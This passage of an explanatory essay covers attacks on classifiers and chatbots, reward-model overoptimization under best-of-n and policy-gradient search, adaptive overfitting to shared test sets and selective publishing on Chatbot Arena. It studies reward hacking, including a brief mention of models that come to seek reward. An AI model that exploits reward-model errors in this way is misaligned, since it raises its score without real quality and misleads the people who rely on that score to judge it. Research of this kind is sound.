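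With language models, it is hard even to define the rules of an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that changes to an image have to be limited, because if an attacker could turn a cat into a dog, the classifier would be correct to call it a dog. No such limit applies to a chatbot that must never give instructions for building a bomb, because it has to withstand every possible text. But if any text is allowed, an attacker can succeed by asking the chatbot to repeat harmful instructions that the attacker has already typed in, which reveals no real weakness.

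Success is also hard to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, partly because both make the same mistakes.

Defenders also can't easily run the worst-case search themselves. Text is made of separate symbols, so gradients help much less than they do with images, and Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Defenders therefore mostly trained their models against known attacks. By the argument about who moves first, this protects against a fixed distribution of attacks but not against someone who studies the trained model. This may explain how newer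 models can be harder to attack on average while, in Rando and colleagues' view, their worst-case security has barely improved.

### What a defence has to cover

The same network can count as a success or a failure depending on how the adversary is defined. Mądry and his co-authors' best network for handwritten digits got more than 89% right against the strongest attacks they tried. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, so it succeeded under a game-theoretic definition with that limit. Gilmer and colleagues considered an adversary who only needs the digit to stay readable. They reduced the network's accuracy to 0% by changing only the background, with no limit on how much. Even drawing a line across the image at random usually fooled the network, with a median of six tries.

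Carlini and colleagues would not say that this broke the defence, because an attack has to respect the defence's stated limits. They call these limits, together with the attacker's assumed goals and knowledge, a threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. But a defender who expects real attackers has to base the limits on what those attackers can do, and a network that fails whenever someone scribbles on the background is of little use against them.

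The defender also has to estimate how often attacks will come. Suppose an undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right on ordinary images and nothing right under attack. The most robust model on the leaderboard, which gets 93.6% right on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack, is the better choice only if more than about 7.3% of the images are attacks. The minimax rule doesn't take this share into account, so a defender following it would choose the robust model even if one image in a million were an attack, just as the inspector following it rejected the shells. Goodfellow reports a similar threshold, 7.1%, for a pair of ImageNet models, but warns that the share of attacks may depend on which model the defender chooses, since attackers may prefer the more vulnerable one.

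## Searching for answers that a reward model scores highly

Nearly everything a reward model scores comes from a search for high scores, whereas most images that reach a deployed classifier come from people who are not looking for its mistakes. The reward model's developers run the search themselves and want it to find good answers, so the search can go wrong without an attacker.

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to show how good the answer is. To train one, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, many thousands of times, and adjust the network until the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. In the usual design, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance. The score is the proxy, U, and the true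 value, V, is people's own judgment, which would be too slow and expensive to collect for every answer.

### Three selectors and 1,000 answers

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a score U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the model's error. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average answer therefore has a V of 0, and about one in 44 has a V above 2. A language model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, and the owner is willing to use any answer with a U of at least 2.

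Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest U. The variances of V and X add up to 2, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top U is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. V and X have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given total, and the winner's V is about 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives V's expected share of the score, for normal errors in general, as Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Even if the error had nine times the variance of V, the top answer would have a V of about 1.0.

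Now suppose the owner picks at random among the answers that pass. About 79 answers (7.9%) have a U of at least 2, which is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. Their average U is 2.64, so their average V is 1.32.

A hostile selector can see V and gives the owner the passing answer with the lowest V. Among the 79 passing answers, V has a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.76. The lowest of 79 draws lies about 2.42 standard deviations below the mean, so the selector can find an answer with a V of 1.32 − 2.42 × 0.76, or roughly −0.5.

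| Selector | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Highest U of 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Random answer with U of at least 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Lowest V among answers with U of at least 2 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Random answer, no scoring | 0 | 0 |

The hostile selector is an adversary under the game-theoretic definition, with the passing answers as the permitted inputs. Best-of-n chooses from the same 1,000 answers and faulty scores, and does the owner more good than any other selector in the table. An owner who took the score at face value could still be disappointed, because they would expect a V of 4.6. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But an overestimate alone does not make the chosen answer worse than the alternatives.

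### When extreme errors are common

If the error X is normally distributed, it exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If X instead follows a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much thicker tails, it exceeds 10 about once in 200 draws. This distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

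The top U among 1,000 answers is now typically about 27, but the expected V of that answer is very small. To reach 27, an answer could combine a V of 3 with an error of 24, or a V of 0 with an error of 27. A V of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a V of 0, while an error of 24 is only about 1.4 times as common as one of 27. The score therefore comes almost entirely from the error. With normal errors, the combination with the higher V is more likely. A U of 4.6 is about 200 times more likely to come from a V and an error of 2.3 each than from a V of 0 and an error of 4.6.

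| Number of answers | V of the winner, normal error | V of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns for a slightly different search, which accepts any output with a U of at least t. As t grows, the expected V returns to its ordinary average if V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently thinner tail. The expected V grows without limit if X has a light enough tail, as a normal error does, and V has no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

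*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes the heavy-tailed case as a negative correlation between the score and the goal among the top scores. This fits the right-hand column, where a larger search finds higher scores and lower values. But the column never goes below 0, and it cannot when errors are independent. For any given error, an answer with higher V is more likely to win, so at worst, selection is unrelated to V.

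Heavy-tailed errors can also make a common safeguard fail. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. With the t-distributed error, one output in 2 million has an error above 1,000. If training raised that rate to one in 1,000, the average score would rise by about 2, while the KL divergence would stay below 0.01. Kwa and his co-authors prove that under any heavy-tailed error, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score this way, with a KL divergence as close to 0 as desired and no gain in V.

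Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched directly for strings that this reward model would overrate. A language model that used the best string in 1% of its answers would have raised its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The evidence covers two models and an incomplete search, but it suggests that heavy tails are not the main reason optimizing against reward models goes wrong.

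### When a higher score costs quality

A search can do harm only if V and X are linked. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a natural way for this to happen, in which the proxy leaves out some of the things people care about and all of those things compete for the same resources. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easier to measure, so U is the sum of only those two.

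Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below 0. V starts at 18.8. As the search shifts resources to revenue and engagement, which it can score, V rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at 0. U rises the whole time, from 6 to 14.1.

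Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method and any choice of measured attributes. The theorem applies to search carried to its limit, and the early gains in the example are real.

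The same trade-off fits into the example with 1,000 answers. Suppose that answers differ in how much confident padding they contain, and that each unit of padding, T, adds 2 to the reward model's error and takes 1 away from V. Then

V = Q − T, X = Z + 2T, and U = V + X = Q + Z + T,

where Q is the quality of an answer with average padding and Z is the ordinary error. Q and Z are standard normal, T is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and all three are independent. U now has a variance of 4, so the top U is 3.24 × 2, or about 6.5. The covariance of V and U is 1 − 2 = −1. Dividing it by the variance of U shows that each extra point of score comes, on average, with a quarter of a point less V. The winner's V is therefore about −1.6, well below the 0 of a random answer.

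If the variance of padding were exactly 1, the covariance would be 0 and the search would achieve nothing, while below 1 the search would help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves more generally that, for normal distributions, pushing the score up also pushes V up if V varies more than the error does, however V and the error are correlated. In the padding example, V has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 9, so this guarantee does not apply.

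*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that search can do harm even without a trade-off. The reward model's errors can be normally distributed and average zero at every level of V, but if they vary most where V is lowest, the highest scores eventually come from the worst answers. In one of the paper's simulations, this made best-of-n do worse than choosing at random. The reward models in failing cases could still look accurate by ordinary standards, and one ranked answers with 83% accuracy.

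The link between the error and V can matter more than how heavy the error's tail is. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where V is small, and V falls to its minimum as the score rises. Making the error's tail thinner makes V fall faster. They call V's fall to its minimum the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, V stays below some level short of its maximum. In the benign form, V still reaches its maximum, although the score becomes less and less informative about differences among the top answers.

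So the same search can help, achieve nothing or do harm, depending on how the evaluator's errors relate to the true value. It resembles an adversary only when it does harm, and even then it does less harm than the worst case. In the padding example, a hostile selector who had to reach a U of 2 could find an answer with a V of about −5.2, while best-of-n ends at −1.6. As in the grading example, the harm can occur without intent. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the optimizer need not represent the defect. The padded answer meets the functional definition, as the copied lines did.

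### Training by policy gradient

Unlike best-of-n, policy gradient changes the language model's weights. It raises the probability of outputs in proportion to how far they score above the current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors in the reward matter for this kind of search.

In a softmax policy, each output has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. If the outputs share no features, training on exact gradients changes the logit of output y at the rate

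π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its proxy reward and r̄ is the current average reward. An output that scores far above average but has a probability of one in a million gets almost no push. Best-of-n also rarely finds such an output with 1,000 draws, but with a million draws it probably will, and then picks it if nothing scores higher.

Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start, training on either produces nearly the same policy up to a time T. A larger T requires those outputs to be much less probable. If the features have length 1 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the two policies are guaranteed to stay within 1% of each other up to T = 1, provided the affected outputs start with a combined probability below about one in a million. For T = 2, the guarantee requires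 a combined probability below about one in 24 billion. The theorem is therefore of little use for very long training, in which a rare fault has time to grow.

Some errors in a proxy reward can help training. In simulations by Shang and co-authors, the best output earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 0.1% and the mediocre one with 20%. The average reward is then −0.64. Both outputs score well above that, but training also weights each output by its probability, so it reinforces the mediocre output about 175 times as strongly. As the mediocre output takes over, the average climbs towards 0.8, the best output is only 0.2 above it, and training stalls. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output is above average, and its probability grows from the start. Shang and co-authors prove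 that the delay caused by the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

An error in the other direction can cause the same delay. If a bad output is common at the start and the proxy rates it as mediocre, training can stall on that output even though the best output scores highest. But a reward error is mostly harmless if the poor output still scores below the initial average, because such outputs usually do not gain probability.

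All this holds for a simplified model. The policy is linear, so each output's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. There is a single prompt, the learning rate is very small, and training uses exact gradients rather than estimates from sampled answers. The result about mediocre outputs also assumes that outputs share no features. If the best and the mediocre output do share features, learning one can help with the other.

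The researchers then trained four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true value. Ranking accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model, is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher. The researchers changed this measure so that a wrong ranking didn't count as an error if the worse answer still scored below the language model's average. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the largest improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. So the theorem about improbable outputs may be right but explain little about which reward models work in practice.

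Another experiment supports the argument about mediocre outputs. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one if it earned half a point for each, but learned both if it earned credit only for satisfying both. For some pairs of constraints, though, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed.

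### When the true value turns down

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and treated the large model's scores for those answers as their true value.

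With best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at n = 20, the gains would be gone by about n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. For policy gradient, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d).

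Larger reward models and more training data led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more, although the team compared only two sizes. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. Policy gradient used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL limit may not suit both methods.

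The three selectors help explain why these curves bend. If the errors had been independent and normal, V would have risen throughout, as Gao and colleagues note. They attribute the bend mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect a link between error and value, though they allow that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues do not expect their models to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models that can, such as models that have come to seek reward.

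Later work asked when a decline happens at all. Suppose u is an answer's score rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true value at that rank. Best-of-n then has the expected value

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top ranks as n grows. With 64 answers, 47% of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because only ranks matter.

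Khalaf and colleagues conclude from this kind of formula that the true value has at most one turning point as n grows. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't always hold. If Q(u) = u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, then V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 30) + n/(n + 1000), which climbs to 0.70 at n = 6, falls to 0.29 by n = 170 and is back at 0.53 by n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues correctly state that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q. So if answers keep getting better as the reward model ranks them higher, V(n) cannot decline, however inaccurate the model's scores are.

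Khalaf and colleagues also tested the method on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. Their small reward models were trained on a larger one's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the true value rose and then fell. In others, the small model disagreed with the larger one from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare on tasks with checkable answers. They used four reward models to choose among 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When the models were given both the question and the answers, none showed a clear decline in its share of correct choices as the number of candidates grew. When they were given only the answers, one model did best with 4 candidates, and its share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower with 256. In a larger public collection, with 65 combinations of task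 and reward model and 32 answers per prompt, all the failures came from code generation.

### Measuring the error where the search goes

An average over all answers can miss the errors that matter. Suppose only the top 0.1% of scores are misleading. A search over 10 answers picks one with a misleading score about 1% of the time, but a search over 1,000 does so more often than not, as with the repeated lines in the grading example. A developer who plans to generate 1,000 answers needs to know how good the top-scoring ones are, and ranking accuracy across ordinary pairs is a poor measure of that.

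Gui and colleagues' method uses half of the labelled data to compare the true value of the top-scoring answers with the overall average. If the top answers are worse than average, it sets a limit on n. It then checks the limit on the other half, because the data used to choose a limit are a poor test of it. On the public collection, this comparison predicted where a limit would help about as well as ranking accuracy did, so it is better used alongside the usual tests than in place of them.

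Khalaf and colleagues use a set of true scores to find the n at which further selection stops helping. They also consider a softer rule that draws an answer with probability proportional to e^(λU), where a smaller λ gives less weight to high scores. In a simulation in which the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, choosing λ well gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top answer, once there were around 50 candidates. In the heavy-tailed example above, stopping at 10 answers gives a V of 0.69, almost six times what 1,000 answers give.

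More training data also allows more search, but only a little more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that true performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further search does not improve true performance, and doubling the data raises log M by only 0.69. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

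In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that measurement can be enough. They argue that some mismatch between what developers want and what a system learns is inevitable, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. They therefore call for a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. A proof by Gui and colleagues partly supports them. It shows that a fault confined to a small enough fraction of top scores leaves almost no trace in a smaller search, so tests with 256 answers cannot show that searching 100,000 would be safe. This is a reason to search no further than the tests did, and developers can set that limit for best-of-n even without knowing where optimization becomes harmful. The limit is harder to apply to policy gradient, where each update changes which answers are common.

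Planning for a hostile selector would be safer still, but it can mean giving up the whole benefit of the search. In the first example, a hostile selector could force a V of −0.5, while a random answer gives 0. An owner who follows the minimax rule therefore stops using the reward model and gives up a V of 2.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the same result in their model. If the system may destroy any amount of an unmeasured good for a tiny gain in score, people get the best guarantee by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume only that the system never wastes resources, so it sacrifices an unmeasured good only when this frees resources for a measured one. Under that assumption, people can guarantee an improvement by measuring the attributes they currently care about most, and by revising the proxy or stopping the system before it has moved far.

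## Honest researchers sharing one test set

A reward model misjudges some answers because of what it learned in training, but a test set can mislead people even if every label in it is correct, because it is only a sample. A classifier that gets 80% of all photographs right may get 82% right on 1,000 photographs that happen to suit it. U is accuracy on the test set, V is accuracy on the population the photographs came from, and the difference between them is luck.

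This luck does little harm if researchers use the test set once. But they usually keep only the changes that raised the score and build the next model on them. Some of those changes made the model better, while others merely suit these 1,000 photographs. Over many rounds the lucky changes can add up, although nobody has cheated. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

### How luck adds up

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The analyst had 10,000 items for training and another 10,000 held back for testing. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations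 and classified items by a vote among them. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-back items, which were no longer a fair test because the analyst had used them to choose the attributes.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) turned the same weakness into an attack on competition leaderboards. Suppose an attacker submits 999 lists of random answers to a test with 2,120 yes/no questions. The best list will score about 53.5%. The attacker then takes the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and combines them into a final list by majority vote on each question. These lists average only about 50.9%, but the vote combines their small advantages, and the final list scores about 65%. On new questions it would still be right half the time.

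### What it costs to cover every analyst

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can move a score. For a model chosen without looking at the n test items, the probability that U and V differ by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2ε²n).

To estimate one model's accuracy within 5 points at 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.05 and require the whole expression to be at most 0.05, which takes 738 items. With 1,000 models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by more than 5 points is at most 1,000 times as large. Keeping that chance to at most 0.05 takes 2,120 items, less than three times as many as for one model.

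The inequality holds only if the test items are independent of the model. The attacker's final list was the 1,000th submission to a test of this size, and its score was off by 15 points. One safe method is to test each model on fresh items, but 1,000 models would need 2,120 items each, or about 2.1 million in all. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) calls this method data splitting and describes it as valid but inefficient.

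A guarantee that needs less test data must account for how researchers choose their models, but nobody can write down the rule a whole research community follows. Theorists therefore allow any rule. The next model can depend in any way on all the earlier models and scores, and the guarantee must hold even for the rule that exploits them best. This makes the analyst an adaptive adversary, like McIlroy's program. Theorists treat the analyst this way because they don't know the rule, without implying that the analyst is hostile, and Wald gave the same justification for treating nature as an opponent. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) still follows this convention, counting a method as accurate only if it works with probability at least 9/10 for every population and every analyst.

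### Telling researchers less

The Ladder reduces overfitting to the shared test set by publishing fewer new scores. The leaderboard compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the researcher learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

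With a step of 1.7 points, the best score can improve only about 60 times, however many models people submit. A full record of the competition can therefore consist of only the times and sizes of those improvements. This makes the number of possible histories small enough that Blum and Hardt can apply Hoeffding's inequality to every model that could appear in any of them. In the example, their theorem requires about 350,000 test items.

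Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-back data. The analyst can use the training data freely. When the analyst submits a model to be checked, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-back accuracy with noise added. After a fixed number of these held-back answers, it stops answering any queries. In the coin-toss experiment this prevented the overfitting, and in a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

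| Method | Items for 1,000 models | Items for 1 million models |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, one test set | 2,120 | 3,501 |
| Fresh items for each model | 2.1 million | 3.5 billion |
| The Ladder, best score only | 350,000 | 540,000 |
| Reusable holdout, budget of 1 | 6.9 million | 11 million |

The last row applies Dwork and colleagues' theorem to the example's numbers. For 1,000 models, the proven guarantee requires more data than testing each model on fresh data, even with a budget so small that a single overfitted model could use it up. The method saves data only when the number of models is very large. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and chose looser ones for their experiments.

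Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method with a sample of n items can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ questions from a worst-case analyst. They assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. The analyst knows the population but not which items are in the sample. It asks roughly n² questions, designed so that accurate answers give away one item, and repeats this until it has recovered nearly all of them. It can then ask about a property that none of the recovered items has but much of the population does. It also encrypts the questions so that the method cannot use them to learn about the rest of the population and work out the right answers.

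Later the same year, *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to nearly n², about as many questions as efficient methods were known to handle. For 2,120 items, n² is about 4.5 million. The Ladder can handle more submissions because it does not give an accurate score for every one. A real researcher also knows far less than this analyst, who already knows the population that everyone else is trying to learn about.

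### What happened to real test sets

By the late 2010s, thousands of papers had reported accuracy on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who checked the labels. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from about a decade of research on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

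The pattern of these drops doesn't fit severe overfitting. Researchers had more time to adapt the later models to the old images, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most accuracy, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, an early method fell from 85.6% on the old test set to 73.1% on the new one, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and with 1.1 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

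Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new test set than on the old one, but 2.1 points higher when they rebuilt the new set from the images that workers selected most often. They could not, however, exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

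Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because Kaggle usually splits a single test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and on the private part only at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores for 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They looked most closely at the four accuracy-scored competitions with the most submissions. In those four, the public and private scores differed by at most about a point, even among the top 10% of entries.

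One of the four, a speech recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items. On a yes/no task of that size, an attacker who controlled every submission could have combined random guesses by majority vote to reach about 94% accuracy on the public items. In the real contest, the top entries scored slightly higher on the private items than on the public ones.

Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a split that was not properly random and the others had very little test data. One public part contained 90 items, and another competition had recordings from only seven people. In several competitions, however, a stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best entries, so mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

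The worst-case model predicted far more damage than occurred. Some experienced researchers had also expected worse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by these results. But the theorists were offering a guarantee for every analyst rather than a forecast, so it had to cover people who behave much worse than Kaggle's contestants.

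### Analysts who forget, and models that are alike

Blum and Hardt suggested one reason for the mild results. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one ignore most of the information in the scores, so they are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another reason, which is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Take two models that are each right on 80% of 10,000 items. If their mistakes are unrelated, luck typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.6 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 95% of the items, the typical shift is about 0.2 points, so the worse model is less likely to score higher by luck.

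Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, tried to define analysts who are realistic but still adaptive. Their analyst has a memory, which each new answer changes and which determines the next question. A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets. If two such analysts start with different memories but then receive the same answers, the difference between their memories shrinks at each step by at least a factor λ, which is below 1. The number of test items needed is roughly proportional to

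log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ),

times the logarithm of the number of questions. The fraction is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 458 for λ = 0.99. So an analyst who forgets quickly costs little more than one who fixed every question in advance, while one who forgets almost nothing costs nearly as much as the worst case.

A "conservative" analyst does the opposite and is influenced less and less by new answers. Gradient descent with shrinking steps fits this description. Each step queries the data for a gradient, and the later answers hardly change the weights. Zrnic and Hardt offer this as a reason gradient descent overfits much less than one might expect from a procedure that consults the same data thousands of times.

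These results require the analyst's memory to have limited precision. Otherwise, an analyst could store every past answer in ever smaller decimal places, and Zrnic and Hardt prove that both kinds of analyst could then overfit as badly as the worst case. Showing the analyst only the last few questions and answers is not enough either, because a question can contain a coded record of earlier answers. Zrnic and Hardt do not measure how quickly real researchers forget, so their results show that milder assumptions can work, but not that those assumptions describe Kaggle.

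### Leaderboards where companies choose what to publish

Language models have brought a different kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for image tasks.

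Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much their scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error, and that every company may test variants if there is capacity. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and said this gain would vanish as new votes came in. It also objected that the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed.

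The two sides' figures are compatible. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes narrow the margins, and new votes after release dilute the excess. If a released model had 1,000 votes from private testing and then received 2,000 new ones, about a third of the excess would remain.

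Collecting fresh votes does not settle what the score ought to measure. If V is how much Arena's visitors like a model, picking their favourite variant is a good way to raise it, as LMArena argues. If V is usefulness in general, a company can raise U without raising V by fitting the visitors' tastes. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, making Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning examples raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about Arena itself.

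Meta did more than pick its best-scoring variant. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena described the Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. Willison also thought Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues missed the main point, that hiding the losing scores rewards companies for gaming the system. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the rules that Arena (2026) last updated in April, still lets companies test several variants before a release. The score of a model tested this way stays marked as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes.

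### When a shared search gets close to the worst case

The number of submissions matters less than what people do with the scores. On a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, the best of 500 lists of random answers scores about 1.5 points too high, while a majority vote among the better-scoring half scores about 5 points too high. Honest researchers mostly do something like picking the best list, and they start from models that resemble each other. The risk of inflated scores grows when the test set is small, when every submission gets an exact score and when someone combines many scores to build the next model.

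An automated search can still be far from the worst case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that adjust a model's training settings by repeatedly checking its score on the same validation data. In about 60% of runs, the program's final choice did at least as well on separate test data as any setting that had led earlier in the run.

Well-meaning researchers can still produce the worst case. Dwork and colleagues' analyst and Blum and Hardt's attacker used almost the same method. Each kept whatever agreed with the test labels slightly more often than chance, then took a vote. Only the attacker is an adversary under the intentional definition, but under the functional definition the analyst's classifier is one too if the analyst keeps it because of its 63% score.

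## Traits that spread because they pass a test: a bacterium and an image network

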